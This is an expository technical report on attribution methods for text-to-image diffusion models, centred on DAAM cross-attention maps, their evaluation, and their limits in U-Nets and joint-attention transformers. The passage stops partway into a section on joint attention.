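# Explaining image generators: cross-attention maps compared with rollout, gradient and perturbation methods

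## How image generators differ from classifiers, and what an explanation can be asked

A text-to-image generator is a system of neural networks that turns a written prompt into a picture. Most current generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it over many passes until a picture remains. An explanation of the picture is usually an attribution, which scores how much each part of the input, or each pairing of a word with an image region, contributed to the output. Many attribution methods come from work on classifiers, which are networks that assign an image or a text to a category. A generator produces a picture instead of a category, and this difference affects which explanations make sense for it.

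### From prompt to picture

Early diffusion models worked directly on pixels, which was slow and took a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) ran diffusion only on compressed versions of pictures, called latents. They first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder turns a picture into a latent, a small array of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from it. In an example from the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a picture of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers at each location. According to *Generative Models* (2026), nearly all large image and video generators now run diffusion on latents.

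Generation starts with a text encoder, usually a pretrained language model, which splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector. The encoder mixes information between tokens, so the vector for "car" in "a red car" may already contain information about "red". A random number generator then fills a latent-sized array with noise. A number called the seed determines this noise, so the same prompt, seed and settings reproduce the same picture. The denoising network takes the noisy latent, the text vectors and the number of the current step, and predicts the noise. The sampler removes part of the predicted noise from the latent and passes the result back to the network. *Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability* (Lakhani, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, puts the usual number of denoising steps at anywhere from tens to many hundreds.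 After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass.

The network acquires this skill from real pictures with artificial noise. Training takes the latent $z_0$ of a picture and mixes in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows, so that a high $t$ means almost pure noise. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ sees $z_t$, $t$ and the encoded text $c$, and training minimises the average of $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\|^2$. Generation runs in the opposite direction. With the standard sampler, each step computes

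$$z_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(z_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\right)+\sigma_t\eta$$

where $\alpha_t$ sets how much signal survives step $t$ and $\eta$ is a little fresh noise. Some samplers leave the fresh noise out, which makes everything after the starting noise deterministic. In either case each step works on the output of the step before. A word that altered the latent early therefore goes on affecting the picture, even if the network makes no further use of that word.

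Many generators use classifier-free guidance, which combines a prediction made with the prompt and one made without it. The attention to the prompt inside the network therefore covers only part of the computation that changes the latent. Some recent models, including the widely used open families Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, are strictly rectified flows, which connect picture and noise by a straight line, $z_t=(1-t)z_0+t\epsilon$. *ConceptAttention* (2025), which studies both families, calls them diffusion models for convenience, as most people do.

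### Attention

Words reach the image mainly through attention, an operation that lets one set of positions collect information from another. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the form that image generators use:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each row of $Q$ is a query, a vector for a position that receives information. Each row of $K$ is a key, a vector for a position that supplies information, and the matching row of $V$ is the value, the information supplied. The dot product of a query and a key gives a score. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each key vector, keeps them in a range where training works well. The softmax then exponentiates each query's scores and divides the results by their sum, so the query's weights are positive and add up to one.

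Suppose an image location has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the tokens "red", "car" and "street". The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the location receives the sum of the three tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. A heat map displays only the weights, but a token with a large weight adds almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero.

A layer runs several such computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own learned projections. The original transformer has eight heads per layer. Each head gives its own attention weight between a location and a word, so anyone drawing a map has to decide how to combine the heads.

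Generators arrange attention in different ways, depending on where the queries, keys and values come from.

| Kind | Queries | Keys and values | What the weights connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | Image locations | The same image locations | Regions with regions |
| Cross-attention | Image locations | Prompt tokens | Regions with words, from text to image only |
| Joint attention | Prompt tokens and image patches in one sequence | The same sequence | Words and regions in every pairing and both directions |

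In the cross-attention layers used by Rombach and colleagues, the queries come from the network's current image features, and the keys and values come from the text encoder. For $N$ image locations and $M$ tokens, each head produces an $N\times M$ table of weights. Each column contains one token's weights at every image location, so it can be arranged on the image grid as a map. Methods such as DAAM (Diffusion Attentive Attribution Maps) combine these maps over heads, layers and steps. Self-attention makes the result harder to interpret, because after a location has received information from "dog", the next self-attention layer can spread that information to neighbouring locations, and the cross-attention weights don't show this transfer.

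Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) argued in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, that feeding a fixed text representation into the network through cross-attention is not ideal. Their design joins text tokens and image patches into one sequence for the attention operation, while each modality keeps its own weights. The text representation can therefore change in response to the image. Each patch's softmax runs over the other patches as well as the words, so its weights on the words no longer sum to one. By the later layers, the position that began as "dog" holds a mixture of text and image information. A condensed summary of the whole prompt, together with the step number, also modulates the network's features through a separate route that attention maps do not show.

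### U-Nets and diffusion transformers

The denoising network comes in two main designs. A U-Net consists largely of convolutions, which combine neighbouring locations. It shrinks the image grid in stages and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the first half to the second. Attention layers sit at some of these stages, so their maps have different resolutions. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL are U-Nets. *oboro* (2025), a paper on a newer generator, dates the design's dominance to about 2023.

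*Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) introduced the diffusion transformer as an alternative to the U-Net. It cuts the latent into small patches, treats each patch as a token and sends the whole sequence through a stack of transformer blocks. A latent of 32 by 32 locations, cut into patches of 2 by 2, gives 256 image tokens. The experiments showed that the U-Net's built-in assumptions about space are not crucial to good results, and the design has since spread to most advanced models. The original version took a category label instead of a prompt. According to *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025), one successor, PixArt-α, added text through cross-attention, while Stable Diffusion 3's architecture uses joint attention. Whether a diffusion transformer has a cross-attention map to draw therefore depends on how it takes in text.

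### Choosing a target

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one score per category in a single pass. It is usually clear what to explain, and the user asks which pixels raised the score of the winning category.

An image generator gives the user far more numbers to choose from than a classifier does. For a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, the decoder returns 196,608 numbers, and the denoising network predicts another 4,096 at every step. None of these is the result in the way that "dog, 0.93" is a classifier's result, so the user must first choose a target, the single number that the attribution method will explain. If $G(p,s)$ is the picture that prompt $p$ and seed $s$ produce, the target can be a function $T(G(p,s))$, such as the mean brightness of one region or the score that a separate classifier gives the picture for "dog". With a classifier score, the attribution explains the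 classifier's quirks along with the generator's. The target can also lie inside the process, such as the noise that the network predicts for one region at one step.

Two attributions for the same image can differ and both be correct if they explain different targets. For the prompt "a black dog on a white beach", the word "black" should receive a high score if the target is the brightness of the dog's region. If the target is how strongly a classifier recognises a dog there, "black" may receive almost none of the attribution and "dog" nearly all of it.

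Heat maps for classifiers and for generators also cover different things, although they look alike. A classifier's heat map shows which input pixels may have caused one output score, whereas a cross-attention map shows which regions of the output one word may have influenced. In effect, the cross-attention map has a separate target for every location, but it doesn't specify what that target is. Much of its appeal is that nobody has to choose a target, because the weights can be read off during generation. However, a bright patch for "dog" doesn't show whether the word supplied the animal's shape, its colour or merely the fact that something is there.

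An explanation of this kind is local, in the sense that Lakhani and colleagues adopt, because it concerns one prompt and one seed. With another seed, the dog may appear elsewhere or have a different coat. A general claim about how the generator treats the word "dog" needs evidence from many pictures.

### What a user can ask

The most common question is which word in the prompt shaped a given region of the image. For example, a user asks for a red car and a blue house but gets a red house, and wants to know whether the word "red" affected the house as well as the car.

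One can also ask when during generation something happened. In early work that Lakhani and colleagues treat as seminal, Choi and colleagues used the ratio of signal to noise at each step to describe generation as moving from coarse to fine. Later studies in the review differ on timing. Gandikota and colleagues placed layout early and texture late, whereas Qu and colleagues found meaningful associations between text and image only in certain middle and late steps. These studies measured different things, so their findings need not conflict, but the answer to "when" depends on the target, as does the answer to "which word".

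A further question is which layer, head or part of the pipeline carried the influence. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which Basu and colleagues altered internal states and observed the effect. They found that visual concepts such as an artistic style were spread over many layers of the denoising network but could be localised in the text encoder. A follow-up study traced style and general facts to particular cross-attention layers. If that holds widely, averaging over all layers dilutes the contribution of the few that matter for such concepts.

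Finally, a user may want to know which training images mattered, for instance in a copyright dispute. The direct way to determine an image's influence is to retrain the model without it, but this takes a great deal of computation, so researchers have developed approximations. This report covers only the other three questions, which concern words, timing and components.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

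An explanation can be good in two ways, whatever question it answers. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated them for language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. For a heat map, this mostly means matching what a person would expect, such as the outline of the named object. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. Since nobody can observe that process directly, a workable definition for image generators is narrower, and calls an explanation faithful if it agrees with what changes the model's output.

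An invented example shows how much a map's plausibility can differ from its faithfulness. A user generates "a dog on a beach" and requests a map for "dog". The tool ignores the generator, runs an object detector on the finished picture and shades the dog. Viewers would accept the map, and it would overlap almost perfectly with a hand-drawn outline. Yet it would look the same if "dog" had no effect and "beach" had produced the dog because the training pictures of beaches often included dogs. If deleting "beach" while keeping the same seed turns a wet retriever into a dry pug, then a map for "beach" that highlights the dog would be faithful, even though most people would think it was a mistake.

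Jacovi and Goldberg concluded from such cases that a test of faithfulness should not use human judgements of the explanation or human labels. A person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. By this standard, comparing an explanation of an image generator with object outlines, by far the easiest test to run, measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. It may still be the right test if the aim is to find objects in pictures.

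Jacovi and Goldberg describe erasure as a more suitable test for heat maps. The experimenter removes the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and checks that the output changes, or removes the lowest-ranked parts and checks that it does not. They note that this test assumes the parts of the input contribute independently. Prompts often violate that assumption. For example, "red" has little effect without a noun to colour, and a single score for "red" cannot represent this dependence.

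They also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must fail on some inputs, and users need to know for which models and inputs it is faithful enough. There is still no settled way to measure this. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) found no agreed metric for explanations of language models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls validating faithfulness an open problem, partly because different tests can give conflicting results.

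### What researchers have studied

Lakhani and colleagues provide the best count of the work on diffusion models. They collected 1,489 records from four databases and Elicit, an AI search tool. After removing duplicates, they screened 1,281 titles and abstracts and read 176 papers in full. Of these, 64 met their criteria, and another 17, found mainly through citations, brought the total to 81. Of the 81 studies, 43 per cent analyse latent spaces (a label that also covers the network's internal features), 20 per cent data attribution, and 19 per cent the dynamics of denoising. Another 9 per cent analyse outputs as a whole, and the remaining 9 per cent cover other themes.

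Only five of the 16 studies under "data attribution" in this scheme trace training images. Another identifies which type of model made an image, and the other ten concern input attribution, where the review places cross-attention and saliency methods for prompts. (The review's classification tree has ten studies under input attribution, but its table lists eleven.) Using the count of ten, about one in eight of the review's studies deals with the question that most users would ask first. These ten include causal interventions and measures from information theory as well as attention maps. Some relevant work is classified elsewhere. For example, the review puts a study that adapts two classifier methods, the gradient-based Grad-CAM and the perturbation method RISE, under latent spaces.

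Most of the evidence concerns U-Nets. The review's tally of architectures has 35 entries for the U-Net versions of Stable Diffusion, 43 for other U-Nets and four for diffusion transformers. The journal accepted the article in December 2025, but the searches ran from 20 to 28 March that year. The counts therefore omit later work, including most of the work on diffusion transformers, which advanced generators now use.

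The February 2025 survey by Lin and colleagues covers more kinds of model than the review, but in less depth. It includes text-to-image diffusion models, models such as CLIP that match pictures with captions, and language models that accept images. It sorts methods by whether they were adapted from language models or developed for multimodal ones, and connects them to uses such as model editing. It also has sections on cross-attention, training data and heat maps, and describes extracting circuits from multimodal models as an open problem, so Lakhani and colleagues define it too narrowly when they say it focuses mainly on tracing neuron-level circuits. For a reader judging a heat map, the survey is the better guide to where the method came from, while the review better shows how much work on diffusion models supports it.

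Lin and colleagues consider cross-attention well studied in U-Nets, at least for image editing and for prompts that combine several objects, but still an open question in diffusion transformers. A year later, *DreamReader* (2026), which presents a toolkit meant to bring the methods together, still described interpretability work on diffusion models as fragmented and tied to particular architectures.

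## Building a cross-attention map for a word

Tang, Pandey and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, asked which parts of a generated picture each word of the prompt influences most. Their method, DAAM, produces a heat map for each word. It requires access to the network's internals but no training or extra passes through the network. Much later work on cross-attention maps uses or adapts it.

### The DAAM procedure

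Making a map involves four operations:

1. Generate the picture as usual and store the token's grid of weights from every cross-attention head at every denoising step.
2. Enlarge every grid to a common size. The grids in Stable Diffusion 1.5 measure 64 by 64, 32 by 32 or 16 by 16, so a single weight from the coarsest of these covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels in a picture of 512 by 512. Interpolation smooths the joins.
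3. Add up the enlarged grids over all heads, layers and denoising steps. The sum is the heat map.
4. If the task calls for a region with a sharp edge, keep only the locations where the map reaches a chosen fraction $\tau$ of its own maximum.

In symbols, the map for token $k$ is

$$D_k[x,y]=\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\sum_{h}\mathrm{enlarge}\!\left(A^{(i,h)}_{t,k}\right)[x,y]$$

where $A^{(i,h)}_{t,k}$ is the grid from head $h$ of layer $i$ at denoising step $t$. The sharp-edged region contains the locations where $D_k[x,y]\ge\tau\max D_k$. Stable Diffusion 1 has 128 cross-attention heads across all its layers, so with 50 denoising steps one token's map is the sum of 6,400 grids. Some papers average the grids instead, which changes the scale of the map but not its appearance.

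The threshold needs care because it is relative to each map's own peak. Suppose the average weight peaks at 0.50 for "dog" and at 0.02 for a comma. With $\tau=0.4$ the cut-offs are 0.20 and 0.008, and both tokens get a solid-looking region. Coverage therefore measures how evenly a token's weights are distributed, not how large they are. This makes one conclusion in the first version of the DAAM paper doubtful. In 500 pictures, the regions for conjunctions and punctuation covered 37 to 44 per cent of the image on average, while most other parts of speech covered 28 to 32 per cent. Tang and colleagues inferred that conjunctions and punctuation influenced the pictures most. The later version notes that the weights for a comma in one of its examples are weak in absolute terms.

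### Reasons for using attention

Tang and colleagues considered the two usual families of attribution methods for images and rejected both. Gradient methods calculate how a tiny change in the input would alter the output, which requires a backward pass through the network. Tang and colleagues wanted an attribution for every pixel, so they would have needed a separate backward pass through all the denoising steps for each one, or 262,144 passes for a 512 by 512 image. This objection is weaker for a user who wants to explain a single number, such as the brightness of one region, because that takes only one backward pass.

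Perturbation methods change the input and measure how the output changes. In pilot experiments, changing the prompt produced very different pictures, so there was no stable image on which to locate the effect of a word. Attention was used instead because work on language models had found that attention weights indicate attribution, although other researchers had already disputed this.

Better evidence that the weights matter came from image editing. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) ran Google's generator Imagen on an original and an edited prompt side by side, from the same seed. At each denoising step, they replaced the edited run's attention weights with the original run's, but kept the edited prompt's value vectors. Changing "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake" with only the seed fixed produced a cake with a completely different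 shape, but when they also copied the weights, the new cake kept the old one's position and form. Copying only the weights for "butterfly" preserved the butterfly while its surroundings changed. They could also multiply one word's weights by a factor between −2 and 2, for instance to make a ball more or less fluffy.

These experiments changed the weights and observed the result, so they are evidence that the weights help determine the layout. They don't validate a DAAM map. Hertz and colleagues kept the heads separate when they copied weights and averaged them only for illustrations. They also present only example pictures as evidence and don't report how often the edits succeed.

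### Agreement with object outlines

Tang and colleagues tested how well DAAM's maps locate objects. The final version of their paper (ACL 2023) uses two sets of 100 pictures generated with Stable Diffusion 2.0. The prompts for the first set, COCO-Gen, were captions from COCO, a public collection of captioned photographs. For the second, Unreal-Gen, they swapped nouns between captions to get improbable scenes. Two annotators outlined the objects that the nouns named.

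On COCO-Gen, with a threshold of 0.4, the mean IoU was 0.648 for nouns in COCO's 80 object categories and 0.607 for all nouns. If the map's region and the outline were equal in size, an IoU of 0.648 would mean that each covered about 79 per cent of the other. A mask over the whole image scored 0.204 and 0.211 respectively, which are also the average shares of the image that the objects occupied. The maps were therefore far better than chance at finding fairly small targets.

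How DAAM compares with trained object finders depends on which nouns are counted. The paper's first version used 150 pictures per set and average precision, another score for agreement between regions. Three models trained on COCO's categories scored between 74 and 79 on those categories, against 54 for DAAM. When Tang and colleagues counted all nouns, the trained models fell to between 23 and 24, and DAAM scored 45. The trained models have no label for most nouns outside their 80 categories, so the second result reflects their vocabulary more than the precision of DAAM's maps.

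Words such as "running" and "blue" have no obvious outline, so Tang and colleagues used human ratings for these. For each of 2,800 word-prompt pairs, three crowd workers rated how relevant the word was to the highlighted area. The workers could also report that the picture was too poor or that the word was missing from it, and they often did so for prepositions, conjunctions, participles, articles and punctuation. Tang and colleagues conceded that a map for "quickly" could just as well explain "running", and said they aimed to demonstrate plausibility. They nevertheless claim in their conclusion that the tests prove the method correct, although outlines and ratings measure only plausibility.

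In *Open-Vocabulary Attention Maps with Token Optimization for Semantic Segmentation in Diffusion Models*, Marcos-Manchón, Alcover-Couso and colleagues (2024) ran DAAM on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It had an IoU of 0.662 on 600 pictures from simple prompts of the form "A photograph of a" followed by the object, but 0.484 on 1,100 pictures from harder prompts taken from COCO captions. By object, DAAM scored 0.83 for cats and 0.23 for people. Comparing IoUs from different papers is therefore of little use unless the prompts and objects match.

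Marcos-Manchón and colleagues reported 0.704 and 0.582 for their maps, but the improvement over DAAM came from cleaning up the edges. They used self-attention to group locations that belong together, then fitted the mask to the shapes in the finished picture. Without these two steps, their scores were identical to DAAM's. This kind of clean-up makes a map look more convincing but adds no evidence about what the word did.

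### Similar nouns and far-reaching adjectives

Tang and colleagues also used the maps to study how words interfere with each other. They generated 1,000 pictures from prompts that named two objects, such as "a giraffe and a zebra" or "a cake and a bus". In about half the prompts, the two nouns belonged to the same narrow category, such as wild animals or vehicles. Crowd workers identified the objects in each picture. Both objects appeared in 61 per cent of the pictures for dissimilar nouns and in 52 per cent for similar ones.

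The maps overlapped more for similar nouns than for dissimilar ones, with a mean IoU between the two words' regions of 0.467 against 0.229. Overlap was also a good predictor of failure. When it was below 0.4, 72 to 78 per cent of the pictures were correct, depending on the kind of pair, compared with 10 to 36 per cent when it was above 0.6. This does not show that entangled attention causes the failures. Failures could also cause the overlap, since the weights for "giraffe" and "zebra" would both fall on the same animal if the generator drew only one.

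Anyone using this check also needs to know how much maps ordinarily overlap. In a separate sample of 1,000 COCO captions, Tang and colleagues found a mean IoU of 0.475 between words with no grammatical relation and 0.666 between words that refer to the same thing. An overlap of 0.47 is therefore normal in a long caption, even though it was typical of the problem pairs in the short prompts.

In the COCO sample, an adjective's region was usually larger than its noun's, since the area they shared made up 78 per cent of the noun's region but only 62 per cent of the adjective's. One would expect the adjective's region to lie inside the noun's, because an adjective ought to apply to its noun. Tang and colleagues then varied the adjective in "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed". The map for "rusty" spread across the scene, and the shed looked far from clean. The shed turned grey when the shovel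 was "metallic" and wooden when it was "wooden". Changing the colour of a car also changed the colour of the street behind it.

They had used the technique from Prompt-to-Prompt to fix all the cross-attention weights to those of the "rusty" prompt and keep the layout the same. All the shovel pictures therefore shared one set of maps, although their sheds differed. The value vectors changed instead, either for the adjective or for later words whose vectors also contained information about it, so even a correct record of the weights could not have explained why one shed was grey and another wooden.

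### Choosing heads and layers

DAAM weights all heads equally. *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* (2024) introduced head relevance vectors, which estimate how strongly each head responds to concepts such as animals or electronics. While the generator makes random pictures, the method compares each head's image queries with the keys for a list of words, one for each concept. It averages the resulting weights over all image locations and adds one to the head's count for the concept with the highest average. It counts only the top concept because some heads produce larger numbers than others. With 50 denoising steps and 2,100 pictures, the counts for each of the 128 heads add up to 105,000. The vector for "animals" lists every head's count for that concept, rescaled so that the average entry is 1.

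In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) used these vectors to choose which heads to include in a map. They generated 100 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4, ten for each of ten animals, from prompts such as "photo of a monkey". An automatic tool, Grounded-SAM, produced the reference outlines. The table gives the mean IoU for different choices of heads and thresholds.

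| Heads in the map | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 (DAAM) | 0.749 | 0.754 | 0.626 |
| 20 most relevant to animals | 0.744 | 0.700 | 0.539 |
| 30 most relevant | 0.770 | 0.777 | 0.679 |
| 40 most relevant | 0.767 | 0.741 | 0.632 |
| 30 least relevant | 0.665 | 0.617 | 0.465 |

At the best threshold, using 30 heads raised the score from 0.754 to 0.777. But Park and colleagues chose the number 30 on the same pictures they used to report the gain, and at that threshold both 20 and 40 heads did worse than DAAM. The advantage might shrink or disappear on new pictures. The gap between the most and least relevant heads is much larger and appears at every threshold, so it is better evidence that the heads do different things.

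One of their examples is more useful for explanation than the small gain in IoU. The prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk" produced a picture of both an animal and a computer mouse. DAAM's map for "mouse" covered both objects. A map from the 30 heads most relevant to animals covered only the animal, and a map from the 30 most relevant to electronics covered only the computer mouse. If this holds beyond one picture, separate maps could reveal that a picture shows a word in two senses, which an average over all heads hides.

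The choice of layer affects the scores more than the choice of heads. When Marcos-Manchón and colleagues used only the coarse 16 by 16 grids, the IoU on simple prompts was 0.715, slightly higher than with all layers. It was 0.402 with only the finest grids and 0.305 with only the middle ones. They attribute this to the coarse grids' position deep in the network, where processing mainly concerns meaning. Tang and colleagues, working with Stable Diffusion 2.0, found that all layers improved the match. Both teams measured how well the maps located objects, so a layer that controls the style of the whole picture would score badly but could still strongly affect the image.

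### Maps for individual denoising steps

Adding up the weights from all the steps hides any change in them during generation. This does little harm when locating objects, and both Tang and colleagues and Marcos-Manchón and colleagues got their best matches using all the steps. It matters more to a user who wants to know when a word took effect. Hertz and colleagues observed that the structure of the picture is settled in the early steps, so they let users copy the weights for only part of the process. When a prompt was changed from "bicycle" to "car", copying the weights throughout could leave the car looking like the original bicycle.

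Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, kept the maps separate by step. They used DAAM to record weights from Stable Diffusion 1.5 over 30 denoising steps, with 60 prompts and 16 seeds for each prompt. To describe how concentrated a map is, they rescaled its values $p_i$ to sum to one and computed the entropy

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

A map spread evenly over a 64 by 64 grid has an entropy of about 8.32, while one spread evenly over only 64 of those locations has an entropy of 4.16. A second measure was the difference between consecutive maps, which detects a patch that moves without becoming more or less concentrated.

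In one example, a bird on a branch, the weights were broad and changed a lot in the early steps, but changed little near the end. For a pair of words, the smaller of the two maps' values at each location shows overlap, and the difference between the values shows which word has more weight there. In pictures of "a red apple on a wooden table", the map for "apple" stayed on the fruit, while the map for "table" spread over the surface under it.

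Rescaling each map before measuring its entropy discards the word's total weight. Entropy can therefore show that the weights for "bird" became concentrated at some step, but not that the word mattered more from then on. Xiao and Legrady say that their division of the process into four phases is a convention of their interface, and they warn that users may mistake the displays for proof of causation. Their user study had only eight participants, so it provides little more than early feedback on the design.

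### Words outside the prompt

A picture often contains things that the prompt did not name. For these, Marcos-Manchón and colleagues developed open-vocabulary attention maps (OVAM). They generate the picture from the original prompt and store the image queries $Q$. They then encode a second prompt, called the attribution prompt, and pass it through the network's own key projections to get new keys $K'$. The weights are

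$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q{K'}^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

and the rest of the procedure follows DAAM. If the two prompts are identical, so are the maps. In one example, they generated a picture from "monkey with hat walking" and used "mouth" as the attribution prompt, and the map highlighted the monkey's mouth.

The paper says that these weights capture a token's influence on the image. This cannot be true of a word outside the prompt, because its key and value played no part in generating the image. The map for "mouth" shows where the generator's internal features match the word, which helps with finding objects but does not explain why the generated monkey has a mouth.

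OVAM can also search for the most effective token instead of using an ordinary word. Gradient descent adjusts the token's vector until its map fits a correct outline of the object in one picture, which takes less than a minute per object. With these tokens, DAAM's scores rose from 0.662 to 0.797 on simple prompts and from 0.484 to 0.661 on captions. The score for people rose from 0.23 to 0.57, so much of the earlier failure came from using the word "person". However, the new maps are worse explanations, because the search fits them to human outlines and the tokens no longer correspond to anything the user wrote.

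*BiasMap* (Chakraborty, Faklaris and colleagues, 2025) applied OVAM to social bias. The researchers drew one map for a profession in the prompt and another for a gender or race that the prompt did not mention, kept the locations with the highest values in each, and calculated the IoU. They interpret a high overlap as a sign that the generator associates the two concepts. But a high overlap alone is weak evidence of a stereotype, because in a picture of a female doctor, "woman" and "doctor" describe the same person and should overlap even if the generator draws male and female doctors equally often.

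### What the numbers in a map mean

Because the weights at each image location add up to one, a word's weight depends on the other tokens as well as on its own match. Suppose a location has a score of 2 for "dog" and 0 for "beach". The softmax gives "dog" a weight of 0.88. If the user adds "puppy" to the prompt and it also scores 2, the weight for "dog" drops to 0.47, although its score is unchanged. A dim patch can therefore mean that the word fits badly there or that another token fits just as well. The other tokens include some that the user didn't type, such as the markers for the start and end of the prompt. Some of these act as attention sinks, which take a large share of the weight regardless of the content.

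The map also leaves out the value vectors. The size of a token's contribution at one location is its weight multiplied by the length of its value vector. The following numbers are invented, but they illustrate how far the two can diverge:

| Token | Weight | Length of value vector | Size of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.40 |

A cross-attention map would make token A three and a half times as bright as token B at this location, but B adds nearly six times as much to the network's features as A does. The remaining attention weight of 0.10 goes to other tokens.

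The generator computes the value vectors along with the weights, so anyone who records the weights can also record the vectors and check for such reversals. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector is only a partial correction, because two contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel out. The network also passes the combined output of the heads through another learned layer, which may amplify one head and shrink another to almost nothing. DAAM adds up the raw weights without accounting for vector length, cancellation or this later layer.

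### Words mixed by the text encoder

Even a correct measure of a token's contribution may not capture the word's contribution, because the text encoder has already mixed information between words. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder, in which each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (2024) gives the example of "a cat and a dog", where information about the cat enters the vector for "dog". *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) describes such mixing as the cause of small unintended changes to other concepts when one is removed from a generator.

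This mixing could mislead the user who asked for a red car and a blue house and got a red house. In CLIP, the vector for "house" can contain information from "red", which comes earlier in the prompt. The locations on the house might then take their colour from the "house" token and give almost no weight to "red". The map for "red" would be dark over the house even though the word had coloured it.

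*Follow the Flow* (Kaplan, Toker and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a word's vector carries meaning from other words in the prompt. The researchers encoded a whole prompt, replaced the vectors of all but one word or phrase with meaningless padding, and generated a picture from the result. A vision-language model then checked whether the picture showed anything from the rest of the prompt that did not appear when the same word was encoded alone. In the generator FLUX-schnell, this happened in 11 per cent of 15,950 pairs. For example, the token "pool" from "a pool by a table" produced a pool table on its own, although "dog" from "a green dog" produced no visible green. The 11 per cent figure is approximate, because the automatic checker agreed with human annotators in 81 per cent of a sample of cases.

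FLUX's main text encoder is T5, and the results differ for CLIP. Kaplan and colleagues found that CLIP concentrates most of the meaning in one summary token. *Token Merging for Training-Free Semantic Binding in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) likewise notes that the end-of-prompt token often holds the meaning of the whole prompt. Some of a word's influence may therefore reach the picture through a token that people rarely map.

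A related difficulty is that the encoder splits long words and phrases into several tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that one or two tokens usually carry the whole meaning. For "pelican" in FLUX, only the middle of the three fragments, "lic", produced the bird. In CLIP, the token that carries the meaning is consistently the last one. The method behind head relevance vectors averages the maps of all of a word's tokens, which is simple but gives the empty fragments as much weight as the meaningful one.

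*Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) argues that generators seldom use the mixed information. It reports that diffusion transformers commonly rely on the encoder only to merge a word's fragments and to convey word order. Pictures made with just this information matched the prompt as well as pictures made with the full text vectors. The result may not hold for the U-Nets with CLIP encoders that produced most of the maps above.

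Even if most pictures don't need mixing, it can still cause some of the errors that people want explained. Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts that generators had misread, such as one in which a zebra beside a bus station became a zebra crossing. In 93 per cent of these cases, the mistake was already present in the word's vector. When they replaced that vector with one encoded from the short phrase alone, the share of misread prompts in FLUX-schnell fell from 94 to 14 per cent. A map for "zebra" could outline the crossing perfectly without showing that "bus station" had changed the animal into road markings.

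## Attention maps in transformer-based generators

A U-Net generator encodes the prompt once, and all its cross-attention layers use the same text vectors. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, joint attention changes the text vectors at every layer, so a later layer's map for "dog" no longer shows the effect of that word alone. *HeadRouter* (2024), a paper on editing images with these models, also found that the attention weight on text tokens falls in the deeper layers.

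The softmax also covers far more positions. At 1024 by 1024 pixels, the medium-sized Stable Diffusion 3 works with 4,096 image patches and 333 text positions, so each patch's attention weights sum to one across 4,429 positions. Suppose a patch's weights are 0.010 for "dog" and 0.005 for "beach". Rescaling the two weights to sum to one gives 0.67 and 0.33, which look like weights from a U-Net, even though the two words together received only 1.5 per cent of the patch's attention.

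*QK-Edit* (2026) reports that editing techniques from U-Nets also work less well when applied directly to FLUX. Shin, Hwang and colleagues identified one cause in *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025). If an editing method copies the whole attention matrix from the original run, as Prompt-to-Prompt does with cross-attention, it applies weights computed for the original prompt to the text values of the new one. This made the picture unstable when the prompts were very different, and copying only the image queries and keys worked better.

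### The four blocks of joint attention

The scores in joint attention form one square matrix, which splits into four blocks according to whether the query and the key come from the image or the text:

$$QK^{\top}=\begin{bmatrix}Q_{\text{img}}K_{\text{img}}^{\top} & Q_{\text{img}}K_{\text{txt}}^{\top}\\ Q_{\text{txt}}K_{\text{img}}^{\top} & Q_{\text{txt}}K_{\text{txt}}^{\top}\end{bmatrix}$$

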